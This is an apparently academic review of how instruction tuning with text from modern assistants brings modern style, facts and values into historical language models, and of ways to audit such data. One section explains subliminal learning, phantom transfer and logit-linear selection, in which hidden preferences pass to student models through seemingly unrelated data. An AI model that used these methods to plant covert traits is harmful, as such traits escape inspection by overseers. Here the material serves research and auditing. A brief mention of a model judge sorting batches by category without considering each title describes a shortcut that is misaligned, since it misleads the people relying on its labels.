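GPT-4o also favoured particular words. It used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as humans did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. Both words predate 1900, as do "solace", "palpable" and "amidst", which it also overused. Filtering by a list of permitted old words would keep all five, and a historical model trained on the filtered text could learn to use them far more often than they appear in its historical corpus.

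Most of these habits seem to come from instruction tuning. Reinhart and colleagues found that the base versions of Meta's Llama 3 models used most features at rates close to those of human writers, while the instruction-tuned versions differed much more. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

Hedging is more complicated. Reinhart and colleagues cite earlier work that found fewer expressions of certainty or doubt in ChatGPT's text than in human text, and their own results show the same pattern. GPT-4o used words such as "barely" and "nearly" more than humans did, but the Llama models used them less. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more negations and adverbial clauses in scientific text that language models had modified, which suggests more heavily qualified sentences. Assistants may therefore hedge more through clauses beginning with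 "while" or "although" than through words like "perhaps". The same study found fewer dates in the modified text. If assistants also left dates out of historical answers, fact-checkers would have less to check.

According to *SCAR* (2024), GPT-3.5's answers to instructions often shared one structure, with bullet points and similar transitional phrases, while answers by different people varied more. GPT-3.5's content was also more uniform. When asked about sorting algorithms, it reliably described the standard ones, while people sometimes chose odd examples. A dataset written by a single assistant may therefore teach a historical model one way of answering, even though its old corpus contained thousands.

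Newer assistants have not clearly become more varied. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared instruction-tuned models from 2025 with older models and English news. The newer models wrote longer sentences but used a narrower range of words and constructions. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found a smaller vocabulary and more repetition in machine text. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the machine text and 870 times in the paper's large human corpus.

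In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews in the style of particular people. On a map that placed similar texts near one another, each model's reviews formed a separate cluster, and GPT 5.2's cluster was among the four farthest from the human authors. Distances on such a map are only a rough guide, but the separate clusters suggest that models keep their own style even when asked to imitate someone.

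Even two pages by the same person normally differ somewhat. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore divides the gap between machine and human text by the standard error of the differences between consecutive human passages. It also counts a model as failing if its texts resemble one another more than human texts do. A similar check would suit historical instruction data, with passages written before the cutoff as the human comparison.

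These studies all describe style. They show that assistant prose has strong habits, but none estimates how often an assistant introduces a present-day moral assumption.

### Testing imitations of old prose

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens tested whether modern models can avoid these habits when they imitate the past. They compared prompting a modern model, fine-tuning one on old passages, and pretraining a new model on old books.

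For prompting, they gave GPT-4o a passage from a book first published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked for at least 200 more words in the same style. They tried this with one example of period prose and with twenty. For fine-tuning, they trained the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages with their real continuations. The pretrained model was GPT-1914, which has 774 million parameters and was trained on 26.5 billion tokens of books from 1880 to 1914.

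One passage discussed the use of "cold light" in photography. In its continuation, GPT-4o wrote that this "has revolutionized the approach to capturing images", while GPT-1914 wrote about gelatine plates and paper coated with collodion, a substance early photographers used. GPT-1914 was less coherent, but its sentences sounded much more like the original book.

The automatic test used RoBERTa, a smaller language model that the researchers had trained to estimate a text's publication date. They compared the distribution of its estimates for each model's continuations, *P*, with the distribution for the real passages, *Q*. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

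$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far one distribution departs from another. The result is 0 if *P* and *Q* are identical and grows as they separate.

RoBERTa's date estimates for GPT-4o's text peaked in the twenty-first century, and twenty examples worked no better than one. Fine-tuning and pretraining both produced text whose estimated dates were distributed almost the same as those of the real passages. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens warn that this test is not sensitive, because a date estimate probably depends on coarse features of style. A passage could match the style of 1910 and still contain an idea from much later.

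They therefore chose 250 old passages on subjects now understood differently. One encyclopedia entry described Alsace as part of Germany, and another discussed beri-beri, which many then thought was a fungal disease rather than a nutritional deficiency. Other passages differed from modern ones in attitude, such as descriptions of distant countries that made racial generalisations. The researchers wrote a question for each passage and collected answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and versions of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on other passages from the set.

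First, three experts each judged whether 120 answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. After a round of practice and discussion, they agreed 79.4% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, since "plausible" was twice as common as the other verdict. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.554. The experts found the task hard, particularly when it depended on attitudes rather than on facts they could look up, such as who governed Alsace in 1914. The researchers asked, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

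In the second test, new experts saw four unlabelled answers, three by models and one from the period, and had to pick the real one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Source of the text | Divergence in estimated dates | Judged plausible | Picked as the real passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.310 with one example; 0.350 with twenty | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | Not tested | 48% | 4% |
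| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.002 | 80% | 30% |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Real prose, 1905–1914 | Basis for comparison | Not tested | 56% |

The experts picked the real passage 83 times and the fine-tuned model's 45 times. The counts would have been about equal if they couldn't tell the two apart. The fine-tuned model's passages fooled the automatic judge almost completely, but they fooled human readers only some of the time.

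Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tentatively concluded that reliable simulation of the past may require pretraining on old text. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because GPT-1914 did slightly worse than the fine-tuned model on the automatic test and no human judged its output. The case for pretraining rests on the weaknesses of the alternatives and on the fact that a model cannot repeat later text it has never seen. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) adds some direct support. It found that models trained from scratch kept periods more separate than fine-tuned modern models did.

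### Newer assistants are better at period style

The prompting result is out of date. Underwood and Wilkens's later benchmark, *Chronologic*, has 866 questions based on 187 old texts, and each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. On a 100-point scale of how well a model's style fits the requested date, GPT-4o scored 19.6 and sounded 79 years too modern on average. GPT-6-Astra, with no fine-tuning on old prose, scored 99.3 and was off by four years.

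The content improved less. On tasks that required a new passage or a line of dialogue, GPT-4o scored 26.0 and GPT-6-Astra scored 71.4, on a scale that Underwood and colleagues set so that authentic answers would average 90. Claude judged these answers, and its rankings agreed with those of human readers about as often as the readers agreed with one another. The remaining faults included overly pious women and the use of "thee" and "thou" where no one would have said them.

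Instruction data from a 2026 assistant will probably contain fewer anachronistic phrases, so convincing period style is now poor evidence that the content is faithful to the period. An assistant that writes perfect 1884 prose may still exaggerate the period's values or replace them with its own.

Some apparent signs of a modern assistant have another cause. Underwood and colleagues trained a second judge to distinguish authentic old prose from machine imitations. The conversational version of talkie scored only 32.1 out of 100 for authenticity, and its base model, which had no instruction data, scored 32.6. Instruction pairs cannot explain the base model's low score, so the judge must be detecting something else about machine-generated text. The researchers give this measure little weight because fine-tuning raises it easily.

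### Is some anachronism unavoidable?

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens suggest that anachronism may be "in some sense unavoidable". No real conversation exists between a twenty-first-century questioner and a respondent from 1914, so someone today has to invent the examples. They refer to the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that understanding the past always involves a "fusion of horizons" between the interpreter's standpoint and the text's. *Chronologic* repeats the argument and adds that historical models must "lose some of their purity" to be able to talk to us.

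This argument is more convincing for conversations with a historical model than for its training data. People before 1914 also asked questions and received answers. Luo and colleagues made 15 training dialogues from old catechisms and from writers such as Lucian and Dickens, and another 15 from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864, with the replies copied word for word. A model trained on such dialogues can learn how to answer without receiving a modern question until someone uses it. Polay and colleagues describe Reddit users who repeatedly asked talkie to predict Hitler's rise. Those questions reflect hindsight, but asking them does not change the model's parameters.

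The dialogues make up only 30 of the set's 1,030 examples, and someone in the present chose them, but choosing an old reply introduces less modern material than writing a new one. Luo and colleagues argue that deleting later facts from assistant-written answers is not enough, because the answers still have a modern influence on which words and phrasings are probable. On that view, a builder should avoid assistant-written answers, even if some modern influence on the questions is unavoidable.

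Researchers can also use methods that don't require conversation, so a base model is enough. Underwood and colleagues propose taking statements of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring the probability a model assigns to each one in contexts of different dates, countries and genres. Talkie's base model had the best overall score among the open models they tested this way, but they judged none of them accurate enough for such a study.

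Thierry Poibeau argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) that historical models represent the structure of surviving archives, not the minds of past people. He separates claims about texts from claims about public discourse or whole populations. If he is right, no dataset could teach a model what a typical person of 1914 would have said to us. Builders could still aim for answers that agree with the surviving texts. The invented answer about women's employment would fail that standard if most of those texts took a different view.

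## Why can a small instruction set change a model trained on billions of old words?

Instruction sets are tiny compared with pretraining corpora. GPT-1900's set has about 30 million tokens, or 0.14% of its 22 billion pretraining tokens. Luo and colleagues tuned one version of TypewriterLM on only 1,030 examples of up to 2,048 tokens each. That is at most 2.1 million tokens, or 0.0015% of the 140 billion that the base model had processed. They went through the examples 15 times in batches of 16, for just under a thousand updates.

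To limit drift from the language of the corpus, the model was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes most of the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Only 5.6% of the parameters could change. The training still taught the model to answer requests, and it also made the model assign considerably lower probability to descriptions of historical events.

Instruction data can influence a model more than its share of the training tokens suggests, because the old corpus contains nothing like a chat. Special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. These tokens did not appear in TypewriterLM's pretraining data, so the model learns what should follow them only from the instruction pairs. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, cites research suggesting that much of what chat tuning adds to a model is concentrated at these tokens.

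### What fine-tuning changes

As before, fine-tuning lowers the sum of −log p_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t}) over the response tokens, where θ stands for the model's parameters and y_{<t} for the response tokens before position t. The derivative of a single term shows which tokens have the most influence. At each position the model computes a score z_v for every token v on its list and turns the scores into probabilities. For the correct token y_t,

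$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}\left[-\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right] = p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \mathbf{1}[v = y_t]$$

where the last symbol is 1 for the correct token and 0 for any other. Training moves each score the opposite way. If the model already gives the correct token a probability of 0.98, the upward push on its score is only 0.02. If the probability is 0.001, the push is 0.999.

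The model learns almost nothing from words that the old corpus already made likely. It learns most from words that would have been unlikely in a book of the period. For example, a question in such a book might be followed by another question, so the model learns a lot from the start of a direct answer. The builder wants that change, but the model also picks up an assistant's favourite words and balanced clauses for the same reason.

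Much of the change is a shift among ways of writing that the model already has. As a simplification, the base model's continuation of a request can be written as a mixture,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, k)$$

where k is a kind of text, such as an essay, a novel or a household manual. Suppose that after a question about ink stains the manual has a weight of 2%. Raising this to 90% multiplies its odds by 441, which takes less than nine bits of information, and the same shift helps with every practical question. Facts do not work this way. To learn the dates of a hundred later events, a model needs evidence about each one. A small set can therefore change the model's manner across many subjects, while it adds few facts beyond those it states or implies.

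Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how little information such a change needs. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with parameters θ, as the length of the shortest program P that uses the model to reach a score of δ:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

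The program's length includes any training data or added parameters it contains. Nobody can compute the minimum length exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. With modern models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks, but base models often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best results.

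GPT-1900's instruction set is large by this standard. At four characters per token and one bit per character after compression, its 30 million tokens would take up about 15 megabytes, or 100 times as much. A weak historical model probably needs more instruction data than a modern one, but the set still has plenty of room for wording, opinions and facts unrelated to learning to answer.

### Are 1,000 examples enough?

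The view that about 1,000 examples are enough comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The team tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 prompt-response pairs, about 750,000 tokens. Three-quarters of the pairs came from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote 200 of the rest. In a test with 300 prompts, people rated the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

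Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which formats to use when responding to users. Luo and colleagues borrowed the name of this work and followed its example by keeping TypewriterLM's smaller instruction set to about 1,000 examples.

Later research gives more support to the claim that a few examples are enough than to the explanation for it. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, trained models on the 1,000 longest responses from standard datasets and got better results than with carefully selected sets. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that improvements in format levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with thousands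 more.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tried to teach a Llama 3 model about 100 news events from after its cutoff. A model already tuned on multi-step questions learned and used the new facts better than the base model did. Instruction data can therefore add knowledge, which is the risk for a historical model. *LIMA*'s result may also depend on the base model's training data. LLaMA's pretraining data included a great deal of web text, with many helpful answers to strangers. A model of 1900 has fewer such answers in its training data, so more of its manner has to come from the instruction pairs. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the general point that good demonstrations can pass on behaviour that a model would not have produced by itself.

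Laubrock's experiments suggest that tuning may change a model's answers more than the information behind them. Laubrock asked six open models and their tuned versions whether German texts were written by people or by AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the tuning data improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages and reversed them on chat messages, while the information in the internal states changed little.

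If moral questions work the same way, a tuned historical model might retain much of what it learned from its corpus about topics such as corporal punishment, even while its answers follow the instruction data. But a classifier could learn from the correct answers to Laubrock's questions, and no such answer key exists for the opinions of 1900.

### Fine-tuning can change a model's stance quickly

The best evidence about values comes from modern models. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned four base models and tested them during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting, opposing or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

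WildChat is a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral reply about immigration by 0.38, and that probability was close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, raised the probability of a neutral reply by only 0.01 and of a supportive reply by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made models more neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral, refusal-style answers.

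This closely resembles a historical model learning moral framing from Claude or GPT. But the Llama model's earlier training data already included modern arguments about immigration, and so probably included neutral answers too. A historical model might be harder to change, or might learn the stance only in the words of the training pairs.

Even a few examples may affect a model's behavior. *LIMA*'s 1,000 pairs included only 13 full or partial refusals of harmful requests, and the tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. Some of that caution could have come from LLaMA's pretraining. Still, a builder of a historical model could easily overlook 13 cautious answers in a set of tens of thousands.

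### How a judge's taste enters through a ranking

Preference training can change a model's opinions even if the model writes every answer. Its objective is to find a model π that earns high rewards without moving too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

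The reward r(x, y) represents the judge's taste. DPO, the method that talkie's builders used, never asks for the reward as a number. It assumes that the judge prefers one answer to another with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), and learns from the rankings alone. The ideal solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer starts with the probability that the historical model gave it, and the judge's taste then multiplies that probability. An answer that the model would almost never write usually stays rare, but two answers that it might well write can change places.

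In the earlier example, a father asks how to correct a disobedient son. Suppose the model recommends the cane 80% of the time and a quiet talk 20% of the time, and the judge prefers the quiet talk in three comparisons out of four. The difference in reward is ln 3, and the odds of the quiet talk grow by a factor of 3 to the power 1/β. With β = 0.5, that factor is 9, so the model would recommend the quiet talk 69% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is 59,049, and the model would almost never recommend the cane. Actual training usually stops well before this ideal point, but the calculation shows how training can turn a judge's mild preference into a strong one in the model.

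Judges can also reward style over correctness. Raghavendra and colleagues compared a model tuned on *LIMA*'s examples with one tuned on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths-tuned model 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers 84.4% of the time. On multi-step questions, however, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model.

How far a judge moves a model's values depends on the answers it compares. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard preference datasets usually express similar values, so they give the model little information about which values to favor. On one such dataset, DPO lowered the probability of neutral replies about abortion, immigration and climate change by only 0.10 to 0.13. Another method, SimPO, raised support for climate action by 0.27, a larger change. When the team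 deliberately built pairs that expressed different values, preference training could reshape the model's stances. For talkie, the effect of Claude's judgments on moral framing should therefore depend on how often talkie's answers to the same prompt took different moral positions.

### Bird names and the nineteenth century

Narrow training data can also make a modern model act as if it were in the past. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite a December 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that training on outdated bird names made a modern model behave as if it were in the nineteenth century. Betley and colleagues call effects of this kind "weird generalization".

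Ye and colleagues automated the search for datasets with such side effects. Each dataset had about 150 pairs. One of the eight behaviours they looked for was answering as if in the nineteenth century, which they tested with questions like "what year is it?" They found the datasets by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then tried them on five others. Of the datasets that produced the nineteenth-century behaviour, 85% also produced it in all five other models. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

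The side effects were hard to foresee. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read examples from 64 of the datasets, covering all eight behaviours, correctly named one that the data caused. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. A builder who finds nothing odd in a sample of instruction pairs may therefore still be surprised by the trained model.

Tuning a historical model on a modern assistant's writing is the reverse case, and the analogy holds only in part. A modern model was trained on a great deal of nineteenth-century writing, so a few period cues can bring out a whole manner, along with facts that the training pairs never mention. A model trained on text up to 1900 has no twenty-first-century text to draw on, except what leaked into its corpus. Pairs in Claude's style cannot make it produce facts about penicillin unless the pairs or the leaked text mention penicillin.

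Values differ from facts here because many opinions that now seem modern already had supporters before 1900. A model trained on Mill's writing about women's employment can give his views more weight after tuning on a few hundred pairs that express similar ones, and then apply them to questions the pairs didn't cover. The analogy is therefore stronger for moral framing than for facts. A historical model also starts with several voices, and tuning can select among them. Underwood and colleagues note that pretraining on nineteenth-century text does not guarantee "a coherent historical vantage point".

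Gentler training may not solve the problem. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studied how a persona learned in one subject carries over to others when tuning changes all the parameters. For each pair of subjects, a given amount of learning came with about the same amount of carry-over across model families, sizes and common training settings. Adjusting the training settings generally reduced the carry-over only by reducing what the model learned. The student replication of Mr. Chatterbox had a similar trade-off between period style and responsive answers.

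### Can traits pass through unrelated data?

In the cases so far, a reader could in principle see what the model learned from, even if the effect was hard to predict. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass through data with no visible connection to it, which they call subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

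Cloud and colleagues found this only when teacher and student started from the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why that matters. Suppose that both start from the same parameters, and that the teacher's love of owls amounts to a small change Δ in them. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each parameter. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, and

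$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers. A student that started from other parameters has a different J, and the same parameter may have unrelated functions in the two models, so the two changes are not guaranteed to point in similar directions.

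Later experiments have corrected the condition but not overturned it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer between small models that shared neither starting parameters nor the order of their pretraining data. When the models shared both, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any control, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When they shared neither, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A few of these mismatched students gained far more, but the largest gains often followed long training that also damaged the student's language.

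Two other studies found no transfer between different models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), number lists from a Qwen model did not transfer a preference for cats, dogs or tigers to an OLMo model, and lists from OLMo did not transfer one to Qwen. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained student models on ordinary written answers from a teacher model that had learned to count letters. A student from the same base model as the teacher improved, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

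This hidden route should be weak for a historical model, which starts from its own random parameters and learns from a different corpus than Claude or GPT. However, Tang and colleagues found that shared starting parameters gave no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. But the builders of historical models have described using assistants' text and rankings, which carry much less information than those probabilities.

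Light training does not protect a model where the hidden route exists. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adapters like the one used for TypewriterLM. Feng and colleagues dispute this, because full fine-tuning also passes on the trait if there is enough data, but they agree that small adapters strengthen the effect. When trained on the same 25,800 number lists, a fully tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest adapter.

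Visible content can influence any model trained on it. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model is told to favour a target such as the United Kingdom and then answers ordinary instructions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to hint at the preference. Student models from other families still pick up the preference when trained on the remaining answers. Feng and colleagues report that these answers keep subtle traces of it, which people and language models can often spot. A filter that removes later inventions and events from historical instruction data could similarly leave moral framing behind.

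Selection alone can also pass on a preference. In logit-linear selection, a teacher with a hidden instruction s scores existing pairs of answers, each with a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻ to a prompt p:

$$w = \log \frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^+ \mid p)} - \log \frac{\pi(r^- \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)}$$

A high score means that the instruction makes the teacher favour the preferred response more strongly. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs can pick up the instructed preference even though the teacher wrote none of them, and Tang and colleagues report that this also works across model families. The judges of historical models have no such hidden instruction, but their ordinary preferences could affect the selection in a similar way, though probably less strongly.

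The hidden route could reopen if builders used a tuned historical model to write training data for its own base model. The two would share their parameters, so traits learned from Claude might pass to the base model through text that contains no modern words. Luo and colleagues came close to this with TypewriterLM's larger instruction set. They used questions by Claude Opus to train the model that wrote the set's questions, but the answers came from old books, so little should pass this way.

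## How is an instruction dataset inspected, and what have inspections found?

Builders and outside researchers can check instruction pairs for modern material before anyone trains a model on them. They can compare words against a dictionary, run a classifier, ask a modern model, measure how improbable a response is under the untuned historical model, or have historians read the pairs without knowing who wrote them. Most published experience with these methods comes from cleaning pretraining corpora, where the inspector looks for a few late books among many old ones. In a set written by Claude or GPT, every response is a late text, so the inspector looks for the later facts, phrases and norms in each one.

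### Checking words against dates of first use

The simplest check compares the year in which a historical dictionary first records each word with the model's cutoff. For a model with a 1900 cutoff, a program would flag "prioritize", and it could search a whole dataset in minutes.

However, searches for modern words often produce false alarms. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) built a corpus of Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and tested a list of modern-looking words by reading the passages where they occurred. This check removed more words from the list than it added. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914, and the Polish for "Polish People's Republic", later the name of the communist state, was already a slogan in 1905–07. The word "telefon" appeared in almost a quarter of the documents.

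Dates are also unreliable evidence that a document is modern. Kocur found a 1908 loan with repayments running to 1968 and a 1905 comic sketch set in 1953. An encyclopedia seemed to mention the year 1989 because the OCR software had misread 1289. Kocur therefore excluded a document for its dates only if its spelling also looked modern, and published a list of 249 doubtful documents for review.

OCR errors can look like new words too. A response from a scanned book may contain "im-possible" or two words run together, and no dictionary lists either. A program that treats every unknown string as modern will reject good historical text, but one that ignores unknown strings will miss real new words. Luo and colleagues faced this problem when they enforced lexical grounding, the rule that a response may use only words from its source passage and a short list of function words. Their program looks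 for an exact match first. If it finds none, it tries a few repairs, such as rejoining a word split across two pages, separating fused words or allowing a different word ending. It accepts the repaired word only if it can still be derived from the passage.

This keeps an assistant's vocabulary out of the response but does not check the date of the passage. If the catalogue had misdated a periodical, the program would still permit every word in it.

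To find old words with new senses, an inspector has to decide what a word means in its sentence and then look up the date of that sense. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* describes a test, based on the *Oxford English Dictionary*, in which a model supplies the missing last word of a sentence. Models could sometimes supply the right word for a later sense by relying on an earlier one, as with "silver", and stronger models did so more often. The researchers therefore adjusted each model's score for its performance on older senses. A human inspector would have similar trouble, since many new senses developed gradually out of old ones. Phrases such as "primary driver" are harder still, because dictionaries rarely date combinations of ordinary words.

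A clean result also means little if the inspector searches for the same words that the builder used for filtering. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a Classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff. In the first version of its corpus, the name of the Guangxu reign (1875–1908) appeared 2,633 times. After cleaning, it did not appear at all, but Liu points out that this only confirms that the cleaning rules ran. Liu then searched for signs of later text that the rules had not used, and found at least four whole books that seem to date from after 1840, a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor, and 14 dates from the 1840s, a decade that the rules had skipped. An instruction dataset could be checked in the same way if its builder left some of the listed words out of the filter and saved them for the audit.

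A word list can't catch a modern text that avoids modern words, so Kocur also checked where 3,978 documents had come from and found 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions. The catalogue's date field had flagged none of them. Builders of instruction data can trace origins more easily, because they can record which person or model wrote and edited each pair as they go.

### Classifiers that estimate a text's date

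A classifier can pick up phrases as well as single words. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. A basic n-gram classifier counts how often each one occurs in texts from before and after the cutoff, and scores a new text *d* by

$$S(d) = \sum_{g \in d} \log \frac{p(g \mid \text{after})}{p(g \mid \text{before})}$$

where *g* runs over the n-grams in the text. A high score suggests a later date. "Primary driver" would raise the score even though both words are old, but a later fact told in old-fashioned phrases might not.

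Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's pretraining documents with an n-gram classifier, but the model still learned about the New Deal and the Second World War. They do not explain why. One possible reason is that they scored whole documents, so a modern footnote would barely change a long book's score. A modern phrase would have a larger effect on the score of an instruction pair of a few hundred words, though there would also be less text to classify. They do not mention running the classifier on talkie's instruction data.

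Neural classifiers are more sensitive, but they still cannot date a single short answer precisely. For *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues trained one on 66,000 passages, with 2,000 from each decade between the 1700s and the 2020s. On new texts from 1831 to 1930 its average error was 16.7 years, by a measure that also penalises vague estimates. They therefore don't treat its estimate as a verdict on any one answer. They rank each answer's error among the errors for real passages of similar length and date. If a model's answers were just like real prose, their ranks would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score for the whole group is

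$$f = 100\left(1 - \frac{\max(0,\, W - W_0)}{0.5 - W_0}\right)$$

where *W* is the distance of the actual ranks from an even spread and *W*₀ is the average distance for groups of real passages of the same size. A score of 100 means that the classifier finds no more difference than chance would produce.

An inspector could apply this method to a whole instruction dataset to detect a small shift across thousands of pairs, even if no single pair looked wrong. But the score would not measure moral framing, since recent models can score almost perfectly and still exaggerate the piety of Victorian women.

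The team's other classifier, for spotting machine imitations, was right on 88.1% of new examples. If assistant-written text is rare, though, most of the responses such a classifier flags could be genuine. Suppose that 500 assistant-written responses are hidden among 49,500 copied from old books, and that the classifier is right 88% of the time on both kinds. It will flag 440 of the 500, but also 5,940 genuine responses, so only about 7% of the flagged responses will be the assistant's. The classifier can help an inspector choose which pairs to read first, but people would still have to read them.

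### Asking a modern model

Builders of finance models usually have a modern assistant screen each pair. For *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, GPT-4.1 judged whether a conversation contained anything unavailable or irrelevant before 2000, and returned a label, a confidence score and a "suspected term" of one to three words. The term lets a person check the reason for each decision. This format suggests that the screen is best suited to content a short term can identify, such as "TikTok", and less suited to an answer that implicitly gives a wife and husband equal authority, which has no single term to report. The researchers acknowledge that their filter is not flawless.

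*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a similar screen that used gpt-5-nano to find facts "that could become outdated". A modern assistant would probably not classify "each choice deserves respect" as such a fact, or as a statement of fact at all.

Modern language models judge factual answers well when they have an authentic answer for comparison. Underwood and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 520 questions, and it failed to reject 2.7% of wrong answers and rejected 4.2% of valid ones. These rates exclude questions on which it did badly, which the researchers had already moved to another kind of test. The model also always saw an authentic answer alongside the one it was judging. Someone inspecting assistant-written pairs usually has no authentic answer to compare them with.

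A judge may also take shortcuts. Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 sort 9,643 books by date in 33 batches, and in six batches it assigned labels by category instead of considering each title.

Norms that the judge shares are the hardest to detect. An assistant trained to prefer balanced, considerate answers will probably treat them as ordinary good writing. Adding more judges will help only if they make different mistakes. If each of three judges misses 20% of the modern norms in a dataset and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of the norms, but if they tend to miss the same ones, the figure could be as high as 20%.

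*Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) provides some evidence that models share mistakes about the past, though on a very different subject. It tested models from six families on historical descriptions of climate, mostly in German, and found that they overestimated warmth in a way that varied with the century. This trend explained only about 1% to 5% of the variation in their errors. The study shows that models from several families can err in the same direction when they read old text, but it cannot establish how they judge morals.

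Builders could measure how often the judge misses modern framing by writing some pairs that are known to have it, mixing them with genuine period answers on the same subjects, and counting how many the judge flags. None of the builders discussed here reports having done this.

### Measuring how much a response surprises the historical model

The untuned historical model can itself help with inspection, because it has not learned a modern assistant's preferences. The usual measure is bits per byte. For a response *y* to an instruction *x*, it is

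$$\text{BPB}(y \mid x) = \frac{-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes}(y)}$$

and a higher value means that the model found the response less predictable. Luo and colleagues used this measure on descriptions of historical events, but it works on any text.

It is good at detecting new words. Kocur put words from before and after 1918 into matching sentences. The largest of the historical Polish models had a loss about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later words, while modern Polish models showed no such gap.

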